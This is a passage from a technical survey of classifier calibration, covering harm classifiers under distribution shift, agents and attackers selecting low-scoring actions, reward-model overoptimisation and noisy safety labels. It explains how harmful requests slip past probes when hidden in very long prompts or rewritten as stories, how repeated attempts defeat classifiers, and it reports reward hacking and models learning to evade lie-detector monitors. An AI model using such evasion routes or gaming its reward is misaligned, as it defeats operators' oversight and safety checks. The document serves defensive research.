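Kang and colleagues propose making a cautious action the default. Their network predicts the reward for each possible action, rather than the image's class, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Naming the right class earns 1, naming a wrong class earns −4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. When an image is so unlike the training data that each prediction falls back to the average reward for that action, the system abstains, because 0 is higher than −3.5.

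In tests on four image datasets, this system abstained more often as the images became less like its training data, whereas an ordinary classifier never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the abstaining system's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The researchers claim only that the choice of training target changes what a network does by default, not that this system is the best method available.

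The method needs more care when harms are rare. Suppose allowing a harmless request has a value of 1, allowing a harmful one has a value of −99, and sending a request to a reviewer has a value of 0. If one training case in a thousand is harmful, allowing everything has an average value of 0.999 − 0.099 = 0.9, so the default is still to allow. The default would change to review only if the value of a missed harm were below −999. On balanced data, allowing everything would have an average value of −49, so the default would be review. However, the system would then also review any familiar request with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of harm in real traffic. Correcting for that would restore the original default, as with the scores.

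An operator who wants a classifier to treat strange requests more cautiously than average ones has to put that caution into the training data. Hein and colleagues did something similar for images. In each training step, half of the examples were noise images, and the target for these was equal probability for every class. Training on only the noise images themselves left similar images that the model still classified with high confidence, so the researchers searched near each noise image for the one with the most confident prediction and trained on that. The model's confidence then fell on noise and on unrelated sets of real images. A developer of a harm classifier could add strange texts with "review" as the target, though this might not work for texts that are strange in other ways.

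### Calibration under realistic shifts

Most inputs that differ from the training data are less extreme than noise. They come from a new camera, a new group of users or a new style of writing. Studies of such changes usually find overconfidence. This is consistent with a drift towards less confident predictions, because accuracy can fall faster than confidence. If a model's average confidence falls from 90% to 60% while its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, the model has become less confident, but its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

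Hekler and colleagues tested six image models on 97 altered versions of ImageNet. On newer photos collected by the original procedure, calibration error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for older models but fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newest models, although their accuracy also fell. The newest models had been underconfident on familiar images, so the shift towards overconfidence cancelled part of their original error.

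This stability is more luck than robustness, and recalibration can undo it. The models' underconfidence on familiar images had offset the effect of the shift, and temperature scaling removed it. For one recent model, EVA, temperature scaling raised the calibration error on the two most severe levels of corruption by 1.8 and 3.4 points. The advantage also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues adapted models to photos of skin lesions, where corruption raised the calibration error of every model, old or new. They attribute the stability on ImageNet mainly to earlier training on huge numbers of similar images.

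*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers 420 models trained on eight tasks. The shifts were all real, such as new medical scanners, different hospital populations and different ways of staining tissue. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Combining several models also improved calibration.

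For single models, the most effective recalibration included some images unrelated to the task. The researchers added photos of textures, equal to about 10% of the recalibration set, and fitted the temperature or other adjustment on the mixture. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical scans, which look nothing like textures. However, it often worsened calibration on familiar images, and for combined models it often worsened calibration under shift too. An operator therefore has to decide how much calibration on ordinary traffic to give up for better calibration on unusual traffic.

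Temperature scaling without such extra images can fail to reduce calibration error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of each of 16 pretrained image models to label satellite and aerial images. Some developers build low-cost harm classifiers in the same way. The study fitted a temperature on 400 clear images and then added simulated clouds. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, calibration error at that level was 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after it. For models pretrained on everyday photos, it went from 24.1% to 25.1%.

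Among the other remedies, averaging five classifiers helped only partly. A classifier based on Gaussian processes, which represents uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. The ranking of the 16 models by calibration on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud. A developer who chooses a model for its good calibration on a standard test may therefore gain nothing once conditions change.

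Lehmann and colleagues suggest that confidence stayed high because the features from the models pretrained on satellite and aerial images changed comparatively little when clouds appeared, so the classifier on top received nearly the same signal as before. Kang and colleagues observed shrinking features, but this explanation means that a network can also fail when its features barely change. The evidence is a correlation across models, and one model with equally stable features was the least overconfident. The clouds were also artificial, so real ones might have a different effect.

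### Harm classifiers on unfamiliar text

There is less direct evidence on harm classifiers. The 2024 study of nine such models, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found large differences in calibration between kinds of text. The first version of Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, had a calibration error of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another.

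Its error also depended on which chat model wrote the text. The calibration error was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from a model called Solar. An operator who replaces the chat model behind a service may therefore need to check the classifier again, even if the users and their requests stay the same. These figures come from small groups of replies, so some of the variation is noise, but the error varied widely for every classifier in the comparison.

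The study also tested prompts from published jailbreaks. WildGuard detected these best of the classifiers, with an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct. WildGuard's calibration error on the same prompts was 34.9%, so its scores were not usable as probabilities even though it detected this new kind of text well.

Temperature scaling and contextual calibration both helped, the first more for classifying replies and the second more for classifying prompts. Contextual calibration estimates how far a model leans towards one verdict when there is no real content to judge, then removes that bias. It needs no labelled examples, which makes it attractive for a new kind of traffic.

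Developers have released many classifiers since these, but the problem may remain. The harm classifiers in Yibo Hu's 2026 comparison were still miscalibrated on benchmarks they had apparently not been trained on.

### From short inputs to long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of a harm classifier under a change of inputs. The researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes a chat model's internal activations as input, here those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chat model computes those activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The researchers used this work in the probes that now screen requests to Gemini.

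They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones was far more expensive. They then tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The long attacks had a harmful request before, after or within a large amount of code. The harmless long prompts had an ordinary coding question in place of the harmful request.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average. This works for short prompts but fails when a short harmful request is inside a very long text. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack scores 9, and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The average is 9 for the attack alone, but about −1 when 900,000 tokens of code surround it. The probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in long ones.

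An attention probe weights tokens by relevance instead of counting them equally. The weights add up to 1 across the prompt, so if the prompt contains enough code, the small weights on the code tokens add up to most of the total. This probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

The researchers then tried probes that use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, so that a short attack can't disappear in the average. In their MultiMax design, several components called heads each take their maximum over all the tokens, and the probe adds up the results. But a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million had a high score by chance, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such token about 59% of the time. At a threshold that flagged only 1.1% of short, harmless coding prompts, one MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also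 flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The selected design takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages as its score. One stray token has less effect than in MultiMax, and code far from an attack cannot lower the attack's score.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
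| Average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| Selected probe, with windows | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 10% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. It started from the attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and found one similar to MultiMax. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

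The results in the table depend on the threshold chosen for each probe. The researchers picked the one with the lowest weighted error on separate prompts, none of them long. They weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. The paper reports error rates, not calibration, but the MultiMax result shows that a false-positive rate measured on short prompts can be useless for long ones.

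The selected probe could handle long prompts, but it still missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 14% and 21% respectively. No classifier was best on every kind of input. Kramár and colleagues recommend training on varied data as well as improving the design, and say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

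The final system combines the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to Flash. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the combined system had a lower error than either classifier alone. Another setting did better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking of the options is unclear.

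This arrangement helps with an unfamiliar attack only if the probe gives it an intermediate score. If the score is close to that of ordinary code, as it would be with the averaging probe, the system allows the request without sending it to the larger model. Lowering the bottom threshold would send more of these attacks to the larger model, but also more harmless traffic. Similarly, in the satellite study, excluding the 10% of images with the lowest confidence stopped improving accuracy as the corruption became severe, because many of the wrong predictions were confident.

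### Detecting strange inputs first

An operator could instead try to recognise unusual inputs before relying on the score. Researchers have developed many out-of-distribution detectors for this. Some treat low classifier confidence as a sign that an input is unusual. Others measure how far the classifier's internal features for an input are from those for the training data.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that it is a mistake in principle to detect unfamiliar inputs by low confidence or unusual features. A classifier has low confidence when it cannot decide between the classes it knows, which can happen with a familiar but ambiguous input and may not happen with a completely new kind of input. Checking for unusual features has a similar weakness, because a classifier learns only the features that help to separate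 its own classes. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs might confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if part of the image resembled a feature it uses.

Researchers trained a network on photos of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it photos of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. A standard detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

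A second experiment estimated the best result any detector could get from a network's features. The researchers trained a separate classifier on features from both familiar and strange images, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the two on the harder sets of images. Choosing the most useful features improved the standard detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one kind of strange image made the detector worse on others, so an operator would have to know in advance which kind to expect. According to Li and colleagues, larger models, combined models and training on examples of strange inputs do not remove the basic mismatch.

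An imperfect detector can still be useful. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests, and Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which low confidence was a surprisingly effective sign of strange images. Lehmann and colleagues consider detectors based on internal features a more promising basis for abstaining than confidence, although they did not test whether such detectors improve calibration. An operator only needs to find some of the inputs whose scores are unreliable, whether or not they came from a different source.

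The objection to confidence-based detectors is stronger for classifiers of rare harms than for ordinary image classifiers. A fallback score of 0.001 means 99.9% confidence that the request is harmless, so a detector that looks for low confidence will miss it. Confidence is also high far from the training data in the setting of Hein and colleagues. Internal features may still reveal that an input is unlike the training data, since the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues describe are measurable even when the score looks ordinary. This would not work for inputs like the dogs, whose features resemble familiar ones, or for inputs that someone has chosen to produce strong signals.

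A detector's usefulness depends on which strange inputs it finds. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the million requests are strange, and 50 of those are harmful. If a detector flags 0.1% of the familiar requests and half of the strange ones, reviewers receive about 1,500 requests, and about 25 of these, or one in 60, are both strange and harmful. The reviews are worthwhile if a missed harm is more than 60 times as bad as a needless review. But if the strange requests have features like those of familiar ones, the same detector flags only about one of the 1,000, and almost all of the reviewers' work is wasted.

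The operator cannot tell in advance which of these will happen, but labels from the flagged requests give some evidence. If one in 60 flagged requests is harmful when the overall rate is one in 1,000, the strange requests that the detector finds are clearly riskier than average, and a score near the base rate is too low for them. The labels don't cover strange requests that the detector misses, so for those the operator still depends on random audits, where they are as rare as before.

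## Actions and inputs selected for a low score

Most of the guarantees so far assume that nobody chose the cases for their scores. That assumption fails when an AI agent drafts a hundred actions and runs the one that looks safest, or when an attacker rewords a request until the system lets it through. The scores can still be right after such selection, and a short proof shows when they are.

### Taking the lowest of N scores

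Suppose an agent draws *N* candidate actions independently from the distribution on which the classifier is calibrated, and runs the one with the lowest score. Let *s_i* be the score of candidate *i*, and let *y_i* be 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Because the candidates are independent, the other scores add no information about candidate *i* once its own score is known:

P(*y_i* = 1 | *s*_1, …, *s_N*) = P(*y_i* = 1 | *s_i*) = *s_i*.

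The agent picks a candidate using only the scores, so if the lowest score is *v*, the chosen action has a chance *v* of being harmful, like any other action with that score. The same holds for any *N* and any rule that uses only the scores.

Suppose Classifier B from the first section scored actions instead of requests. An agent that drew ten candidate actions and ran the one with the lowest score would almost always run one that scored 0.002. About 0.2% of the actions it ran would be harmful, compared with 1% of all candidates.

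*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a more general version, for scores that measure how good an option is. If each score is the option's expected reward given some data, and a rule chooses using only those data, the chosen option's reward equals its score on average. The candidates don't need to be independent, because each score already accounts for all the data the rule uses.

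### The optimizer's curse

The proof seems to contradict a well-known result in decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), every option is worth exactly zero and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages 0.85, and the highest of ten averages 1.54.

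Ben-Haim also gives a short proof. Let *V* be an option's estimate and μ its true value, let *i** be the chosen option and let *j* be the one that is really best. Then

*V_i** − μ_*i** ≥ *V_i** − μ_*j* ≥ *V_j* − μ_*j*.

The first step holds because no option is worth more than *j*, and the second because no estimate is higher than that of *i**. The right-hand side is zero on average, so the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. When the option with the lowest predicted harm is chosen, its estimate is on average no higher than its true harm. If ten actions each have a 5% risk and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the lowest estimate averages about 3.5%.

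Unbiased estimates average 5% over all cases with a true risk of 5%, while calibration means that the true risk averages 5% over all cases with an estimate of 5%. The agent knows the estimates but not the true risks when it chooses, so only calibration keeps it from underestimating the chosen action's risk on average. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, using Bayes' rule, and choosing by the posterior means. If all ten actions have a 5% risk and the prior reflects this, every posterior mean is 5%, so the chosen action's risk is not underestimated.

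Commenters on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* object that the remedy needs a prior that may be hard to justify, and Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from. This objection is strong for an executive choosing among three investments. An operator with labelled traffic, however, can measure how often cases with a given score are harmful. That frequency is the posterior mean the remedy requires, but only for that traffic.

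Passing a threshold also selects for error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that makes an AI system worse by an amount *e*, and a test whose error has a standard deviation of *e*. The error averages zero across all tests, but the change appears to be an improvement only if the error exceeds *e*, and in those cases the error averages about 1.53*e*.

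### When the agent selects on more than the score

An agent usually has a task to finish, so it looks for the action that does the task best among those the classifier allows. Suppose every candidate scores 0.01, the classifier is calibrated, and one candidate in a hundred is harmful. Suppose also that the harmful actions do best at the task, perhaps because skipping a safety check saves time. An agent that takes the best of 100 then picks a harmful action whenever the 100 include one, which has a probability of

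1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen action is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

The score of 0.01 is still correct for a random candidate. The selection proof doesn't apply because the agent's ranking contains information about harm that the score lacks. A weaker connection between harm and performance also makes the score too low for the selected action. If performance follows a normal distribution and harmful actions perform one standard deviation better on average, the best of 100 is harmful about 8% of the time, eight times the predicted rate.

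One remedy is to calibrate the classifier for the actions that the agent would rank first. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) develops a related method, which adjusts a predictor so that picking its top-scored option does at least as well as the best rule in a chosen family. To use multicalibration here, an operator would need to know roughly how the agent ranks its options.

Even an agent that selects actions only by score can cause more harm than the scores imply if its candidates are all ways of doing the same task, because their risks are not independent. Suppose half of all tasks are safe, and every action in them has a 0.1% risk of harm and a score of 0.01. In the other half, every action has a 10% risk, but one in ten scores 0.01 and the rest score 0.10. The classifier is calibrated for randomly chosen actions, because those that score 0.01 come mostly from safe tasks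 and are harmful 1% of the time. But an agent that drafts 50 actions for each task and runs the one with the lowest score will nearly always find one that scores 0.01, even in the dangerous tasks. About 5% of the actions it runs are harmful, five times the rate their scores imply.

Attackers are a more extreme case because their candidates are all versions of one harmful request, so the version that gets through is harmful whatever its score. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 14 attempts give an attacker a better than even chance of getting at least one through, and 45 give a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, but a true-positive rate measured on single attempts will usually overstate the protection against someone who can keep trying.

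### Searches that go beyond the checked cases

A search can also reach points outside the training distribution, where scores depend on how the network extrapolates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious component. If the two are related differently in training and in use, optimising the reward can favour outputs that are high only in the spurious component. The paper gives a two-point example in which the true acceptance rate falls, although the reward looked predictive in training.

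Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the resulting error can be. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities, in a setting where no policy could raise employment above its level under random placement. A standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose placements and to estimate their benefit, still gave estimated gains of around 60%. They also prove that a model can be accurate, stable and calibrated on past data and still produce large false estimates of gains, even when researchers choose a policy with one dataset and evaluate it with another. A bias that is small on past decisions can become large on decisions made under a new policy. Of 55 papers they found in one journal, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

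Even if an agent draws candidate actions from the distribution used to test calibration, it can select one with a score so low that calibration was never checked there. Suppose an operator tests calibration on 10,000 labelled actions, and an agent then draws 100,000 candidates from the same source and runs the one with the lowest score. If there are no ties, each of the 110,000 actions is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chosen action has a 91% chance of scoring lower than every action in the operator's sample.

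Selection also changes which errors matter. The lowest-scoring 1% of actions gets only 1% of the weight in the expected calibration error, but the lowest-scoring of 100 candidates comes from that range 63% of the time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that the result of training on a learned reward depends on how accurate the reward is for the best responses, whereas earlier analyses had used its overall error.

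### Experiments on reward models

Most of the experimental evidence concerns reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use them to train chat models to give higher-scoring answers, or to pick the highest-scoring of *n* answers. Reward models and harm classifiers both produce learned scores that can be used to select outputs or actions, but the selection is for high scores with reward models and low scores with harm classifiers.

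Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. As they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the gain followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are fitted constants. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The gain is highest at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

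Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers outside the training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond the lengths found there. They don't attribute the fall to noise alone because, if the small model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger selection would always raise the true reward, though by less than the score suggested.

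Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under common conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as *n*, the number of answers to choose from, grows. A developer who can measure the true reward on some prompts can look for that point and stop increasing *n* there. They also propose choosing at random among the *n* answers, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen.

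In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the peak gain grows only as the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak by only about 40%. Their experimental results over the same range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, closely matched the predicted curve. The theory also implies that the number of answers to choose from can safely grow roughly in proportion to *M*.

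The same pattern occurs when the score comes from a chat model that grades answers against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one such judge, and had a stronger judge grade the answers every 20 steps. On the medical benchmark, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A constant bias in either judge could not have caused this divergence. Randomly omitting some of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

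| Benchmark | Criteria left out | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

If a score gives little weight to what an answer should avoid, training on it rewards the removal of harmful content only slightly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in its lists of criteria went to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to things it should avoid. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%.

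### Lie detectors used in training

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., June 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested a classifier closer to a harm classifier, a linear probe trained to detect a model's deceptive answers. A simulated careful labeller judged the answers that the probe flagged. A simulated cheap labeller judged the rest and preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and then trained the chat model to score highly on it.

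This could have taught the model to tell lies that the probe misses. But the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model when the threshold was set to catch 99% of lies. Refitting the probe on the trained model's activations left the measured rates essentially unchanged. The researchers used the probe only to route answers to labellers, not as a direct reward. They cite earlier work in which models trained directly against a monitor learned to evade it, and other work in which a strong enough penalty on changing the model prevented this.

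The method depends on whether the probe's training data cover the data used for fine-tuning. When probes were trained on a different dataset, undetected lies stayed close to the earlier level, but for Qwen models the probes flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at a true-positive rate of 90%. When the researchers trained the probe on answers written by other models and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high true-positive rates. Because the researchers chose thresholds by their true-positive rates, mismatched training data led mainly to false alarms. An operator who kept an old threshold might miss more lies instead.

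### Whether overconfidence is the fault

Researchers disagree about whether overconfident scores cause this kind of failure. On one view, training goes wrong because it reinforces answers that the reward model scores highly with little basis. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore reduces each reward in proportion to its uncertainty, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty that favours answers with high estimated reward and low uncertainty. Both methods need reasonably accurate uncertainty estimates.

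The opposing view is that training goes wrong because the reward model ranks bad answers above good ones. Temperature scaling doesn't change that ranking, so the same answer out of *n* still scores highest. Gao and colleagues make this point about their own rescaling. They also expected it to have little or no effect on reinforcement learning, because the training algorithm they used adjusts for the scale of the reward.

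The scale of the reward can matter when developers weigh the reward against something else. If they penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the model moves further. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the penalty changed how far the model moved, not the true reward at a given distance. Correcting the scale would then work like stopping training earlier, which could avoid some of the decline in true reward but would not raise its peak.

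Discounting can change which action has the lower estimated risk if the uncertainty varies between cases. Suppose the base rate of harm is 3%, and the classifier estimates a 1% risk for one action from many similar cases and a 0.5% risk for another from very few. Combining each estimate with the base rate might give 1.1% for the first and 2.5% for the second. Applying a single temperature to all the scores can't reverse their order in this way.

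The second view is therefore right about uniform overconfidence, and discounting helps only where the uncertainty estimates identify the unreliable rankings. They may miss a shortcut the model learned from plentiful data, such as a preference for long answers. Overconfidence is still a separate problem for a threshold on harm, because a score that is too low lets an action through even if the ranking is perfect.

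### Retraining on the selected cases

An operator can label some of the actions the agent chose and retrain the classifier on them. In the example with 100 candidates, ten of the agent's choices would include about six harmful ones, whereas ten random candidates would probably include none. If the classifier can recognise what the harmful actions have in common, it learns to give them high scores. If it can't, the calibrated score for every chosen action is 0.63, and the system blocks the harmless ones too. In both cases, the scores again match the frequency of harm among the actions the agent chose before the retraining.

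The agent then faces new scores and will choose different actions if it searches again or receives more training. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining a reward model in *k* rounds during reinforcement learning. If their fitted constants stay the same from round to round, the true reward rises by β*d* log *k*, so each doubling of *k* adds the same amount. Retraining doesn't recover the part of the shortfall caused by noise.

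*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small language models, again with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation tended to decrease each round, but for most methods the gains became small after the third, and no method had eliminated it after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data. Restarting the chat model from its original version each round was also safer than continuing from the latest version, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

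If the operator leaves the agent unchanged after retraining the classifier, and the agent doesn't use the new scores in its search, the improvement should last as long as the tasks stay similar. An operator can't stop attackers from changing in this way. Attackers can test the new classifier as soon as it is in use, but its training labels cover only what they tried before.

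## Harms for which there are no reliable labels

Training, recalibration and audits all depend on someone deciding whether each case was harmful. Training with a proper loss matches a classifier's scores to how often people label cases harmful, not how often the cases are harmful. If the labelers make consistent mistakes, the classifier learns those mistakes, and checking it against the same people's labels cannot reveal them.

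### What a classifier learns from imperfect labels

Suppose labellers miss a share *m* of harmful cases and wrongly condemn a share *a* of harmless ones. Among cases with a true probability of harm *p*, a fraction *p* are harmful, and labellers mark 1 − *m* of those as harmful. The other 1 − *p* are harmless, and labellers mark *a* of those as harmful too. The share of these cases that gets a harmful label is therefore

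*q* = (1 − *m*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*).

A classifier trained with a proper loss learns to score these cases *q* instead of *p*. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version in which the error rates can differ from case to case.

If labellers miss 40% of harms and never label a harmless case harmful, a classifier calibrated to their labels gives a score of 3% to a request with a true 5% chance of harm. An operator who wants to block every request with more than a 4% chance of harm will let this one through. A reliability diagram based on the same people's labels would show no error, because they label 3% of such requests harmful.

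| True probability of harm | Score if labellers miss 40% of harms | Score if they also condemn 1% of harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 1.06% |
| 5% | 3% | 3.95% |
| 50% | 30% | 30.5% |

For rare harms, labels that wrongly mark requests as harmful distort the scores more than labels that miss real harms. In the last column, about 94% of the "harmful" labels on requests with a true risk of 0.1% are wrong.

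An operator who knows both error rates can recover the true probability as

*p* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *m* − *a*),

or leave the scores alone and lower the threshold, in the first example from 4% to 2.4%. For rare harms, though, the correction needs very accurate error rates. At a true risk of 0.1% and a score of 1.06%, an operator who believes that labellers condemn 0.8% of harmless cases, when they really condemn 1%, will calculate a risk of 0.44%.

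If the miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *a* are the same for every case and add up to less than 1, the scores still rank cases correctly. But labellers probably miss subtle harms more often than obvious ones. Suppose they miss 10% of harms from crude attacks and 90% of harms from elaborate ones. A crude attack with a 5% chance of harm then gets a score of 4.5%, and an elaborate one with a 30% chance gets 3%. Any threshold that blocks the elaborate attack also blocks the crude one, and recalibration cannot reverse their order.

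There is some evidence that error rates differ in this way. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for harm classifiers. They agreed with the original label for 72.5% of the prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for adversarial prompts, which often disguise their purpose, than for the others (18.7% compared with 7.0%). These shares don't measure *m* and *a*, because neither set of labels is known to be correct.

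Menon and colleagues prove that some kinds of varying error leave the ranking unchanged, roughly those in which labellers make most of their mistakes on cases whose true probability is near one-half. They also consider mistakes that are equally likely in both directions but more common for some cases than for others, in which case only a threshold of 0.5 keeps its meaning. An operator who wants to block requests with more than a 4% risk would need to block those scoring above 5.8% where labellers err 2% of the time, and above 13.2% where they err 10% of the time.

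### What more labels can reveal

A score of 3% could mean a true risk of 3% with perfect labellers, a risk of 5% with labellers who miss 40% of harms, or a risk of 30% with labellers who miss 90%. Collecting a million more labels of the same kind would make the 3% more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) states more generally that nobody can identify the error rates from noisy labels without a further assumption.

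Having several people label each case can help estimate how many harms the labelers miss. Suppose two people label the same cases, never mark a harmless case as harmful, and make their mistakes independently. If each marks 3% of cases as harmful, and 1.8% of cases are marked by both, then each has found 60% of the harms that the other found. Each therefore misses about 40% of all harms, and the true rate of harm is about 5%.

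Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, extend this idea to labellers who sometimes miss harm and sometimes report harm that isn't there. With three labellers there are seven unknowns, which are the base rate and two error rates for each person. The eight possible combinations of verdicts supply seven independent frequencies, which are enough to estimate the unknowns if the labellers' mistakes are independent and their verdicts carry some information. Two labellers are enough if the operator can also divide the cases into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group with different rates of harm, and if each labeller's error rates are the same in both groups.

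Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four public datasets to which they had added simulated labelling mistakes. Ordinary Platt scaling on the noisy labels raised the calibration error from 6–11% to 10–14%, while Platt scaling with corrected labels reduced it to 2–3%. They also tested photos of animals and vehicles with real human labels. Recalibrating without the correction brought the scores closer to people's average verdicts but further from the reference labels, and the correction had the opposite effect.

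The assumption that labellers make mistakes independently is least plausible for well-hidden harms. Suppose 40% of harms are invisible to every labeller and every labeller catches the rest. Two labellers then mark exactly the same 3% of cases, and the calculation wrongly gives both a miss rate of zero.

If labels are bad enough, recalibration stops being useful. *LWCal* (2026) tested a recalibration method designed for noisy labels, and the method worked well when 10% to 30% of the labels were wrong. At 40%, the original classifier had a lower cross-entropy than any recalibrated version. The paper advises operators with nearly random labels to collect cleaner ones, model the labeling errors, or stop applying thresholds to the probabilities.

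Labels for harm can be unreliable when people disagree about what is harmful, when the harm appears only years later, when that kind of harm has never happened before, or when the case is too complex for the labeller to judge.

### When people disagree about what is harmful

Measuring an error rate requires a correct label for each case. People who fully understand an insult, threat or offensive joke may still disagree about how to label it. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied Instagram comments that five people had graded for the severity of cyberbullying, using a rubric with examples. All five gave the same grade to only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments that most of them considered cyberbullying.

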